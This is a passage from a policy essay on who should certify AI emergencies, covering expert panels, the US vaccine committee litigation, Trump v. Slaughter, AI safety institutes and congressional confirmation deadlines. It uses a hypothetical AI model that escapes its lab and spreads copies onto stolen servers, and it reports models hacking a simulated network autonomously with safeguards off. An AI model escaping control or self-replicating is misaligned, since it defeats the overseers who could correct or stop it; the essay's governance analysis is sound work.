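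The WHO published the arguments on both sides. Opponents of a declaration noted that the outbreak was largely confined to men who have sex with men, that few patients had become seriously ill, and that a declaration might increase stigma. Supporters feared further waves and thought the virus might establish itself permanently in new countries. The members disagreed less about the case counts than about how to interpret them, and expertise does not resolve that kind of dispute.

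A mistaken WHO declaration also does limited harm. It allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, which governments may disregard and which lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. Tedros could therefore reasonably act on evidence that most of the committee found insufficient. An official who overrode a panel to shut down a lab would need a much better justification.

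The committee's opinion can also delay a declaration, even though the director-general doesn't need its consent. On 22 and 23 January 2020, the committee on the new coronavirus split over whether to call an emergency. The director-general waited for it to meet again and declared one on 30 January. Over that week, confirmed cases reported worldwide rose from under 600 to more than 7,800, partly because of wider testing.

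### The EU's scientific panel

The WHO committee meets when the director-general calls it, but the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel start the process itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI companies. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's stricter class for models with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

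The Commission can then demand information from the company and evaluate the model. If necessary, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel is advisory, since the Commission may decline to act on an alert or act without one.

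A panel's right to issue alerts without being asked helps prevent missed emergencies. An ordinary advisory panel gives its view only on request, so if nobody asks, an official can ignore a danger without rejecting any advice. Once the EU panel sends an alert, the Commission has a reasoned document on file and may later have to explain itself if it does not act.

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, too recently to show how it will treat an alert it finds inconvenient. The procedure also suits slow dangers better than fast ones, because the Commission would normally evaluate a model, and might hold a structured dialogue with the company, before ordering a recall.

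### Replacing the experts

A government that dislikes an expert panel's advice may be able to change that advice by replacing the panel's members, which is called reconstitution. The vaccine committee is the clearest recent example.

On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, saying he wanted to restore public trust in vaccines. He announced the first replacements two days later and appointed more in September and January. Selection had previously taken about two years and involved a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and review by a steering committee. Murphy found that Kennedy's process took less than four months even on the most generous reading.

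The new members soon changed the advice:

- In June 2025 they voted that flu vaccines should no longer contain thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September they stopped recommending COVID vaccines routinely and left the choice to individual patients and their doctors.
- In December they voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

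The government also bypassed the committee that Kennedy had just filled. In January 2026 the CDC's acting head, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 on the recommendations of three senior health officials from outside the CDC. If the law doesn't clearly require a panel's advice, the panel can lose its influence even when all its members stay in place.

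### The balance rule in court

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, relying on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that governs panels advising the executive branch. It requires a panel's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the panel performs. The agency must also guard against improper influence by special interests and by the official who appoints the members.

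In March 2026 Murphy ruled that the groups would probably win. Kennedy's side argued that every new member had an advanced degree and that together they covered a wide range of clinical and research fields. The judge accepted that many were experts in some field, but found that at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. He reasoned that a panel of people from outside the relevant field could not represent the range of opinion within it. He also held that the CDC could not lawfully change the childhood schedule without the committee, because Congress had written the committee into several statutes.

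According to the law firm Groom Law Group, the judge suspended the appointments of 13 members, every vote the new committee had taken, and the January schedule. He did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed. The ruling concerned how the secretary chose the new members and their expertise, so it does little to protect experts from dismissal.

The government appealed only the block on the appointments. The Justice Department complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that the committee had not met between the March ruling and the hearing on 6 October, and had canceled two meetings. The government said that the committee lacked a quorum to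 issue advice on flu shots, and that any new appointments would probably need the court's approval. David Barron, the appeals court's chief judge, said at the hearing that the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified.

The appeal could also make such cases harder to bring. A government brief, *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), raises the possibility that the appeals court will rule that the medical groups have no right to sue over the appointments, or that appointing a member is not the kind of final decision that courts review. Either ruling would leave the balance rule in place but let few people enforce it.

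An earlier dispute at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took a similar course. In October 2017 the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He said this would make the committees more independent, while critics said it would remove many university scientists and leave those with industry funding. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, and in 2020 the federal appeals court in Boston held that judges can enforce the balance rule, though it accepted that an agency may strike the balance in many ways. That year a judge in New York struck down Pruitt's policy in a separate case, more than two years after he announced it. In 2021 the Biden administration's EPA head, Michael Regan, dismissed the members of two of the agency's main science panels, many of them appointed under Trump, so administrations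 of both parties have replaced experts in large numbers.

In both disputes the courts were willing to examine a panel's membership, but they took much longer than an AI emergency would allow. Nine months passed between Kennedy's dismissals and Murphy's order, and the new committee voted on vaccines throughout that time. Suspending the badly chosen members also left the country with no working committee. That is tolerable when a committee meets a few times a year, but dangerous when a model can't be stopped without the committee's finding.

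### Removing officials after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress's standard way to protect officials from this kind of pressure was to let the president remove them only for a good reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court largely ended that protection for anyone who exercises executive power. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and by statute the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities.

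On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections from dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, and that the president can be responsible for those who execute the laws only if he can dismiss them, which lets voters know whom to blame. Roberts also doubted that independence takes politics out of an agency, because an agency shielded from the president tends to become more dependent on Congress. This objection applies to an expert certifier, whose budget Congress would control.

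Justice Sonia Sotomayor and the other dissenters replied that independence was central to Congress's purpose in creating these agencies. ABA Journal describes the FTC firings as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists, the danger the old protections were supposed to prevent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that dozens of multimember agencies have similar protections, which now appear legally precarious.

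The decision leaves Congress some room to protect a panel. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and he contrasted the power to sue on the government's behalf with powers "of an investigative and informative nature." Congress may also set up independent bodies to help with its own work. How far it can protect a panel therefore depends on the effect of the panel's finding.

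| Kind of panel | If the president empties the panel | Can Congress limit the president's power to dismiss members? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The official may act without advice | Possibly, especially if the panel reports to Congress |
| Gatekeeping | Nobody can use the emergency power | Unclear |
| Binding | Nobody can force the official to act | Almost certainly not |

A binding panel would be carrying out a statute against a private company, which the US Supreme Court treats as plainly executive. A gatekeeping panel is a harder case because it gives no orders. Congress could refuse to grant an emergency power at all, so it is arguably free to grant one that depends on an expert finding. The 1792 militia law set a similar condition, with a judge making the finding. Chief Justice Roberts, however, relied on Alexander Hamilton's warning that the unity of the executive would suffer if the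 president needed the cooperation of counselors. Even if the condition is lawful, the president may still be able to dismiss the experts who make the finding.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold limits on the president's power to remove governors of the Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates. Roberts traced those limits to the founders' belief that politics should not interfere with monetary policy (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). Congress could not protect an AI panel's members from removal by placing the panel inside the Federal Reserve, because the Court also said that Congress may not give the bank regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy, according to Jones Day (2026).

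### Fixed terms, staggered seats and outside nominations

Reformers often propose fixed terms for expert certifiers, but a fixed term doesn't stop a president from dismissing members early. Slaughter was dismissed before her seven-year term ended. In a footnote, the US Supreme Court described James Madison's 1789 proposal for a Treasury official who would serve a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President." Terms of that kind remain lawful and would still force regular turnover.

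Staggered seats expire in different years, so no president can fill the whole panel just by waiting. Staggering protects poorly against mass dismissal, however. The vaccine committee's members had overlapping terms, and Kennedy dismissed all of them on the same day. Staggering would work much better for a panel that only informs Congress, since Congress may be able to protect the panel's members from dismissal.

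Outside nomination looks more promising because it limits who can replace a dismissed expert. Congress could require the president to choose from a list drawn up by, say, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. A president who dismissed the whole panel would then have to pick successors from the same pool, so the dismissal would achieve less. Such a rule raises few constitutional problems for an advisory panel. But if members exercise significant government power, they count as officers under the Constitution, and a short or binding list might intrude on the president's right to choose them. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may impose on a president subordinates "with whom he cannot work", although he was discussing dismissal, not nomination.

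Detailed qualifications may be the most practical protection. Murphy was able to measure the new vaccine advisers against a charter that called for expertise in immunization. A statute for an AI panel could demand, for example, recent experience in testing advanced models or defending computer networks. Congress should also write the balance requirement into the statute, because the 1972 law's regulations exempt committees whose work is mainly operational, and that exemption might cover a panel that issues binding findings.

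American panels face another limit on binding power. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a task force of medical experts whose recommendations oblige insurers to cover certain preventive services. The Court upheld their appointment by the health secretary because, although the statute called them independent, the secretary could dismiss them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect. An expert panel that could force a lab to close would probably need similar supervision, unless the president appointed its members with the Senate's consent. Under such supervision, the panel's finding would bind a department only if the department's head let it stand.

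### The invented case

The panel could help in the invented case only if it already existed, because there would be no time to recruit experts on Friday night. A panel that usually meets in public might also have to give 15 days' notice of a meeting under the rule for advisory committees. The rule allows shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, but Congress would do better to exempt emergency sessions and require the reasons to be published afterward. The members would need security clearances, a duty roster and a legal right to see the lab's logs.

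Suppose such a panel is on call and purely advisory. Its members could meet by video on Friday night and investigate why one group estimates 5 percent and the other 40. By Saturday afternoon they might report that the copies cannot pay for servers beyond the first few days, which lowers the estimate, or that they have already stolen login details for other companies, which raises it. Meanwhile the Commerce Secretary could order the lab to cut its connections and adjust the order when the advice arrived. If the Secretary did nothing, a published report recommending action would be hard to ignore three weeks before a vote.

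The Secretary would have to wait for a gatekeeping panel to certify. If its members were still divided on Sunday, nobody could issue an order and the copies would keep spreading. A binding panel that certified on Saturday could force a reluctant Secretary to act, but its members would also have decided that some hospitals should lose a service, and voters could not remove them for that.

Europe's procedure would help little that weekend. The Act generally does not cover the development and testing of a model before its release, so the panel might have no power to send an alert about the escaped model, though it could send one about the lab's public services.

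If emergency powers required a panel's certification, a president who feared bad news before the election could block their use by dismissing the panel on Saturday morning. If the president wanted a shutdown, he or she could appoint friendlier members on Saturday and have a finding by Sunday. The lab could sue over the new members' qualifications, but if the case moved at the pace of the vaccine lawsuit, a judge would not rule until the following summer.

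## An AI safety institute as certifier

To use an expert panel, a government would have to recruit its members, clear them to see secret evidence and keep them on call. An AI safety institute, a government technical body that tests advanced AI models, already employs such people full time. The two most relevant are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both can test models before public release, but neither can force a company to hand over a model or make a finding with legal effect.

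### Two institutes inside departments

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within the government's science department, so its staff answer to that department's minister. The institute tests what developers choose to provide. In November 2026 that included an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which only its developer, OpenAI, could have supplied.

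CAISI is a division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, traces it to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* instead credits Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who relaunched the body under its present name, with creating it. No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could reorganize it again without asking Congress.

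CAISI also depends on companies' consent, because testing before release under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Developers who take part can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. According to S&P Global, his question prompted export chief Jeffrey Kessler's remark about his bureau's tools. The pressure to take part in voluntary testing therefore comes from export law.

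In September a coalition of 20 organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition also said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. This incomplete disclosure is a serious problem for any certifier, because a model can escape long before its developer plans to release it.

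### Why the testers might certify

The head of an AI safety institute is closer to the technical evidence than any other candidate, which is an advantage if the certifier's main task is to judge that evidence. The head manages the people who run the tests and can order another run when a result looks odd. A secretary can question those people, and a president hears a summary of the results.

Institutes can also prepare tests before an emergency. The UK institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest hacking test, and a panel that first met during an emergency would have nothing comparable to use. An institute that tests several companies' models can compare them, which is hard for labs because they don't show each other unreleased work. The June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 centered on such a comparison.

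Existing rules allow government employees to hold classified results and trade secrets. A 2025 bill described by Biometric Update would have relied on this advantage by having the Energy Department run standardized evaluations, some of them classified, to estimate the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The result shows what a testing body can find out and how little legal effect the finding has. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. According to the institute, the new network has stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The institute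 built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Three OpenAI models attempted the test without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

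The conditions favored the attacker. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. The institute had not yet run other labs' models on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's were unusually capable.

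The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if, without human intervention, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability, and it is only one simulated target. But the government's test did separate the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's own assessment had by rating Sol only "High".

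The finding had no legal consequence, since no law required OpenAI to change anything or a minister to respond. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and the public learned the result on 1 December. The National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their defenses, but this advice did not bind OpenAI.

### From a capability to an emergency

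If British law had treated a "Critical" result as a certification, the government would have declared an emergency over a product that OpenAI's customers were already using with its safeguards on. Whether that would have been a false alarm depends on things Zero Energy did not measure, such as how well the safeguards hold, whether someone could steal the weights, and how many important networks are defended no better than the simulated one.

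A capability is something a model can do under test conditions, but an emergency also depends on who can use the model and how soon harm would follow. The FRONTIER Act's standard reflects this by requiring a present or impending risk of harm on a stated scale. A score of 12 out of 12 is good evidence of capability, but testers have no special skill in judging the other factors.

A threshold tied to a test can also go out of date quickly. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the Zero Energy test "to hold for a lot longer". Both Astra models have now solved it in every completed run, so only time and cost can distinguish them on that test. Using a company's scale would be worse, because the company could move the threshold when a product was about to cross it.

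Supporters of the institutes can accept all this and ask for a smaller role than certification. A law could say that when an institute finds a capability above a set level, the responsible secretary must decide within 48 hours whether to act and must publish the reasons. The institute would determine whether the capability exceeds that level, while an accountable official would weigh the harms and could still refuse to act. The EU's scientific panel can already send the European Commission a formal alert, but the alert does not trigger a deadline of this kind.

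### A finding nobody has seen

In June 2026 CAISI's work was used to justify an emergency measure in which CAISI had no formal role. Kessler named CAISI as the department's assessor and also told the House that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models." He declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out.

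The department has not published any CAISI assessment from that week, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found a danger before Lutnick signed, studied the matter only afterward, or disagreed with him. The question is more pressing because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought the company's safeguards were strong. An official who may cite a testing body without producing its finding can benefit from its reputation without accepting its constraints. A signed and dated assessment, written before the order or within a few days of it, would have prevented this, even if the public had to wait for a redacted copy.

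### Bills that would give testing legal force

By early December 2026, several proposals would have made testing compulsory or given it legal weight. They differ widely on who runs the tests, but those that name an official who could stop a model in an emergency name a cabinet secretary.

| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary |
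| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private auditors with a federal licence | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | The government, which would have to approve each release, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing body; companies report incidents | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Senate negotiations | In dispute | The government, with the extent of its power undecided |

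The SAFE AI Act would do the most for a technical institute. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the bill's emergency authority "targeted" and said that states could adopt stronger protections. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft that followed would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally and again before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

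The draft would let CAISI hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and require them to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would thus have more power over the ordinary pace of development than over an emergency, where the Secretary would decide.

The Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. For much of that time, the Secretary might have to certify emergencies with little more information than Lutnick had in June. Starting the testing first would reduce false alarms but leave nobody able to act on a real emergency in the meantime, so this sequence may be right, even though the power would be least reliable when it was new.

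The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this officer would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee the private auditors. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement.

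The text gives technical work some legal weight. If the Secretary has published methods for judging catastrophic risk, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding required for a final order. Congress would receive any assessment within three days of an order, and the company would see it at a hearing where the Secretary had to justify the order. But a Secretary who never published methods would never have to prepare an assessment. Congress could prevent this by requiring the Under Secretary to publish methods by a fixed date.

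Trahan has since revised the bill, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most prescriptive, with a full licensing system. A regulator that can refuse a licence needs an emergency power less often, though refusing a licence would not stop a model that had already escaped from its developer.

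An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have written CAISI into law and required companies to report accidents to it. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Secretary would appoint CAISI's director. The draft relied on disclosure and audits and did not require government approval before release. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge any block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

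The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that under a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of such a check therefore depends on CAISI's staffing. The institute also suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors, since they would have only about five leading labs to cover.

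### What a shutdown power would do to access

OpenAI let the UK institute test an unreleased model with its defenses off. A company that knew the same testers could close it down might provide only what the law required and send lawyers to every meeting. The institute would then learn less, and could miss emergencies it would have caught without that power.

The evidence from June is thin. Anthropic let CAISI test its new safeguards shortly after CAISI's parent department had forced Anthropic's models offline, so one enforcement action did not end cooperation. But Anthropic needed the department to lift the controls, and a company with nothing to gain from the government that month might have behaved differently.

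The obvious reply is to make access compulsory, as the SAFE AI Act would do through its resident evaluators. They could see models and records even if the company didn't trust them. It would be harder for them to get an engineer to mention a worry that nobody had written down, although they would hear more by working in the same office than by visiting.

Another reply is to let the institute test while someone else decides whether to certify an emergency. American aviation works roughly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence after a crash, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Airlines can more easily treat the two differently because they are separate agencies. CAISI and the commerce secretary belong to the same department, so a lab may see little difference between telling the institute something and telling the secretary.

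### Ministers over testers

Because the institutes sit inside departments, a minister can also overrule them or withhold their results. Permanent staff give some protection. Kennedy could replace part-time vaccine advisers within months, but a minister who dismissed a team of testers would lose the people who knew how to run its tests. A minister could still withhold a report without dismissing anyone.

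Congress could require CAISI to send certain findings directly to its committees. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Secretary's duty to notify Congress begins only when the Secretary issues an order, so Congress would receive no such notice if the Secretary refused to act. State attorneys general who had signed up for the auditors' reports might still learn of the danger, since an auditor who discovers a serious new problem must say whether it threatens an imminent catastrophic risk.

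Giving an institute final authority to certify an emergency would remove the minister's veto, but it would face the same legal obstacle under *Trump v. Slaughter* as a binding expert panel. An institute that only tests and reports might keep some independence from the president, but if it could shut down a company, the president could almost certainly dismiss its head.

### The invented case

In the invented case, an institute would help most if it already knew the model. Under Executive Order 14409 it might not, because the lab could have waited until shortly before release to share the model, or declined to share it at all. Under the SAFE AI Act, once its testing rules were in force, evaluators would have examined the model before the lab used it internally, and they might have noticed the escape before the lab called.

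If the testers had to start on Friday evening, they could run the lab's original model against a network like Zero Energy. A run would finish around midday on Saturday at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, or on Sunday afternoon at GPT-6 Astra's. Testing without safeguards is a reason for caution when judging a product on sale, but it would suit this case well because copies on stolen servers might run without the filters the lab puts on its public service.

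A success would support the experts who put the chance of uncontrollable spread at 40 percent, though not conclusively, since real networks have people defending them, while a failure would support the group at 5 percent. Neither result would settle whether hospitals should lose a service to reduce that chance. If the law had let CAISI's director certify an emergency, a tester would have had to decide this over a weekend, three weeks before an election, under a secretary who could dismiss the director before the weekend ended. The lab's managers might also have hesitated to phone CAISI on Friday if it could shut down their lab.

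If the Commerce Secretary withheld the results, the UK institute might be the only other government body that knew about the model, provided the lab had also shared it with the institute. A British finding would have no force in American law, and the lab might have forbidden publication as a condition of access, but the president could not dismiss the people who wrote the finding.

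## Confirmation by the legislature

Supporters of a legislative vote argue mainly that a legislature is the only proposed certifying body in which the government's opponents hold seats. Presidents, department heads and directors of testing institutes all belong to the executive branch, which usually also picks the members of expert panels. An order to shut down an AI model imposes losses on some people to protect others, and neither a test result nor the president's election victory assures those who lose that anyone on their side examined the decision. A patient who loses a hospital service because of the shutdown has more reason to accept the loss if a representative from a party that opposes the president saw the evidence and voted for the order.

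The argument for legislative confirmation is strongest when the vote needs some opposition support. If the president's party can approve an emergency by itself, a vote still forces a public debate but adds little consent from the opposition.

### What happens if nobody votes

A legislature can approve an emergency before anyone uses emergency powers, approve it within a deadline after an official has declared it, or cancel it later. These designs differ most when the legislature does nothing. If approval must come beforehand, the powers never start. If the law sets a deadline, they start at once and lapse when it passes. If the legislature can only cancel, they continue. A legislature can easily fail to act, since a committee chair can hold up a resolution or a leader can refuse to schedule a vote, so the default often decides the outcome.

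Canaparo (2022) argued in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* that Congress should keep the power to declare emergencies for itself in most circumstances. That would protect best against false alarms, but an escaped AI model could spread while members traveled to Washington. Most reformers prefer a deadline for Congress to confirm a declaration. The Brennan Center recommends 30 days, while the Cato Institute proposes about 20 days, or 90 for declarations under IEEPA, the sanctions law.

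US law gives Congress only the power to cancel an emergency, and that power is weaker than Congress intended. Under the 1976 NEA, majorities in both chambers could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ruled against this kind of procedure in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. The House, acting alone under a provision of immigration law, had voted to deport Jagdish Chadha after an immigration judge let him remain in the country. The Court held that the vote changed a person's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which both chambers must pass and present to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 similar provisions.

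Healy explains that Congress amended the NEA in 1985 to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. If every member votes, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives. Congress ended the COVID emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

*Chadha* does not prevent Congress from setting a deadline. A statute can grant a power for only 30 days. The power then expires without Congress canceling it, and a president who wants to continue needs a new law. The president would sign that law, so a simple majority of each chamber would decide whether the power continues.

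### The votes on the border emergency

The 2019 border emergency shows how much it matters whether an emergency continues or lapses by default. President Trump declared it on 15 February, and critics called it a pretext because Congress had just refused most of the money for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and on 14 March the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

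Congress tried again that fall. The resolution passed the Senate 54 to 41 and the House 236 to 174, but Trump vetoed it too. The Senate then voted 53 to 36 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds majority required. The emergency lasted until Biden ended it in January 2021.

Under the original 1976 rule, the emergency would have ended after 27 days. Under a 30-day deadline for confirmation, it would probably have lapsed in mid-March without any member changing their mind, since majorities in both chambers opposed it.

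### The ARTICLE ONE Act

A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would replace the power to cancel an emergency with a 30-day deadline. A president could still declare an emergency at any time, but the declaration would lapse after 30 calendar days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress would also have to approve each standby power the president wanted to keep using, and members could move to strike individual powers from the list. A president who failed to win approval could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. Congress would have to vote again on each yearly renewal.

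The bill limits the usual ways of delaying a vote. A committee would lose control of the resolution after ten days. The Senate could debate it for up to ten hours and the House for up to two, and a filibuster could not block it. Either chamber could end an emergency by withholding approval, so the bill would give Congress more power than it had in 1976, when both chambers had to act. But a deadlock in one chamber could also end a response to a real danger.

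The deadline would also change what party leaders gain by stalling. The NEA requires Congress to consider every six months whether an emergency should continue, and sets a timetable for votes on resolutions to end one. In 2025 House leaders got around that timetable for the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* quotes House rules under which each day for months "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the NEA's purposes. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, leaders could still suspend the voting schedule this way, since each chamber can change its own rules, but without a vote the emergency would expire.

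The bill has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts emergencies in which the president uses only IEEPA, the law best suited to cutting off a US lab's foreign customers. It also covers only NEA declarations, so it would not apply to an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received, or to a cabinet secretary's finding under the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress would have to add a confirmation requirement to those bills separately.

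Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on 20 August 2026 (Rep. Steve Cohen's office, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). An earlier version cleared a House committee in September 2024, and a Senate committee approved its counterpart by 12 to 2 (POGO, *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*). The new bill went to three House committees and has not advanced. Support is unusually broad, and groups from the American Civil Liberties Union to the National Taxpayers Union asked Congress for reform in 2024 (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, 2026). But presidents of either party have little reason to sign such a bill, and without a signature it needs two-thirds of both chambers.

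### Larger majorities over time

A single vote does not stop an emergency from becoming permanent, because members who approved it may find it easier to renew it than to explain why they changed their minds. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes requiring larger majorities as an emergency continues. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require a 60 percent majority, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

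In a full House of Representatives, the required vote would rise from 218 to 261, then 305, then 348. At the last stage, 88 members could end the emergency. Ackerman wanted a minority to hold this power because the people most hurt by emergency measures are often a minority themselves. He would also give opposition parties a majority of seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the members most inclined to doubt the government could see its evidence.

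Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, and every later extension needs the support of 60 percent of members.

The main objection to Ackerman's design is that a small group of legislators could end a response to a real danger, or trade their votes for unrelated favors. This matters for AI because copies of an escaped model could remain on hidden servers for years. Ackerman assumes that a legislature facing a lasting danger will pass ordinary laws to deal with it, which may be too optimistic about Congress. If the plan were an American statute, a later Congress could also replace it by a simple majority vote and the president's signature. Only a constitutional amendment could make the higher thresholds binding.

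### Deadlines in other countries

Other democracies differ in how long a government may act before the legislature votes, how large a majority is needed, and what happens if the legislature doesn't vote.

| Power | Who acts first | Legislature's role | If the legislature does not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, state of defense | Parliament, at the government's request | Two-thirds of votes cast in the Bundestag, including a majority of all its members, plus the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states | No state of defense, unless an armed attack is under way and parliament cannot decide at once |
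| France, state of emergency | Cabinet | Must pass a law to continue it past 12 days | It lapses |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Both houses must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them | The regulations lapse |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | Cabinet | The government must submit a motion within seven sitting days, and either house can reject it | It continues until a house rejects it or its time limit expires |
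| South Korea, martial law | President | A majority of all members can demand its end | It continues |

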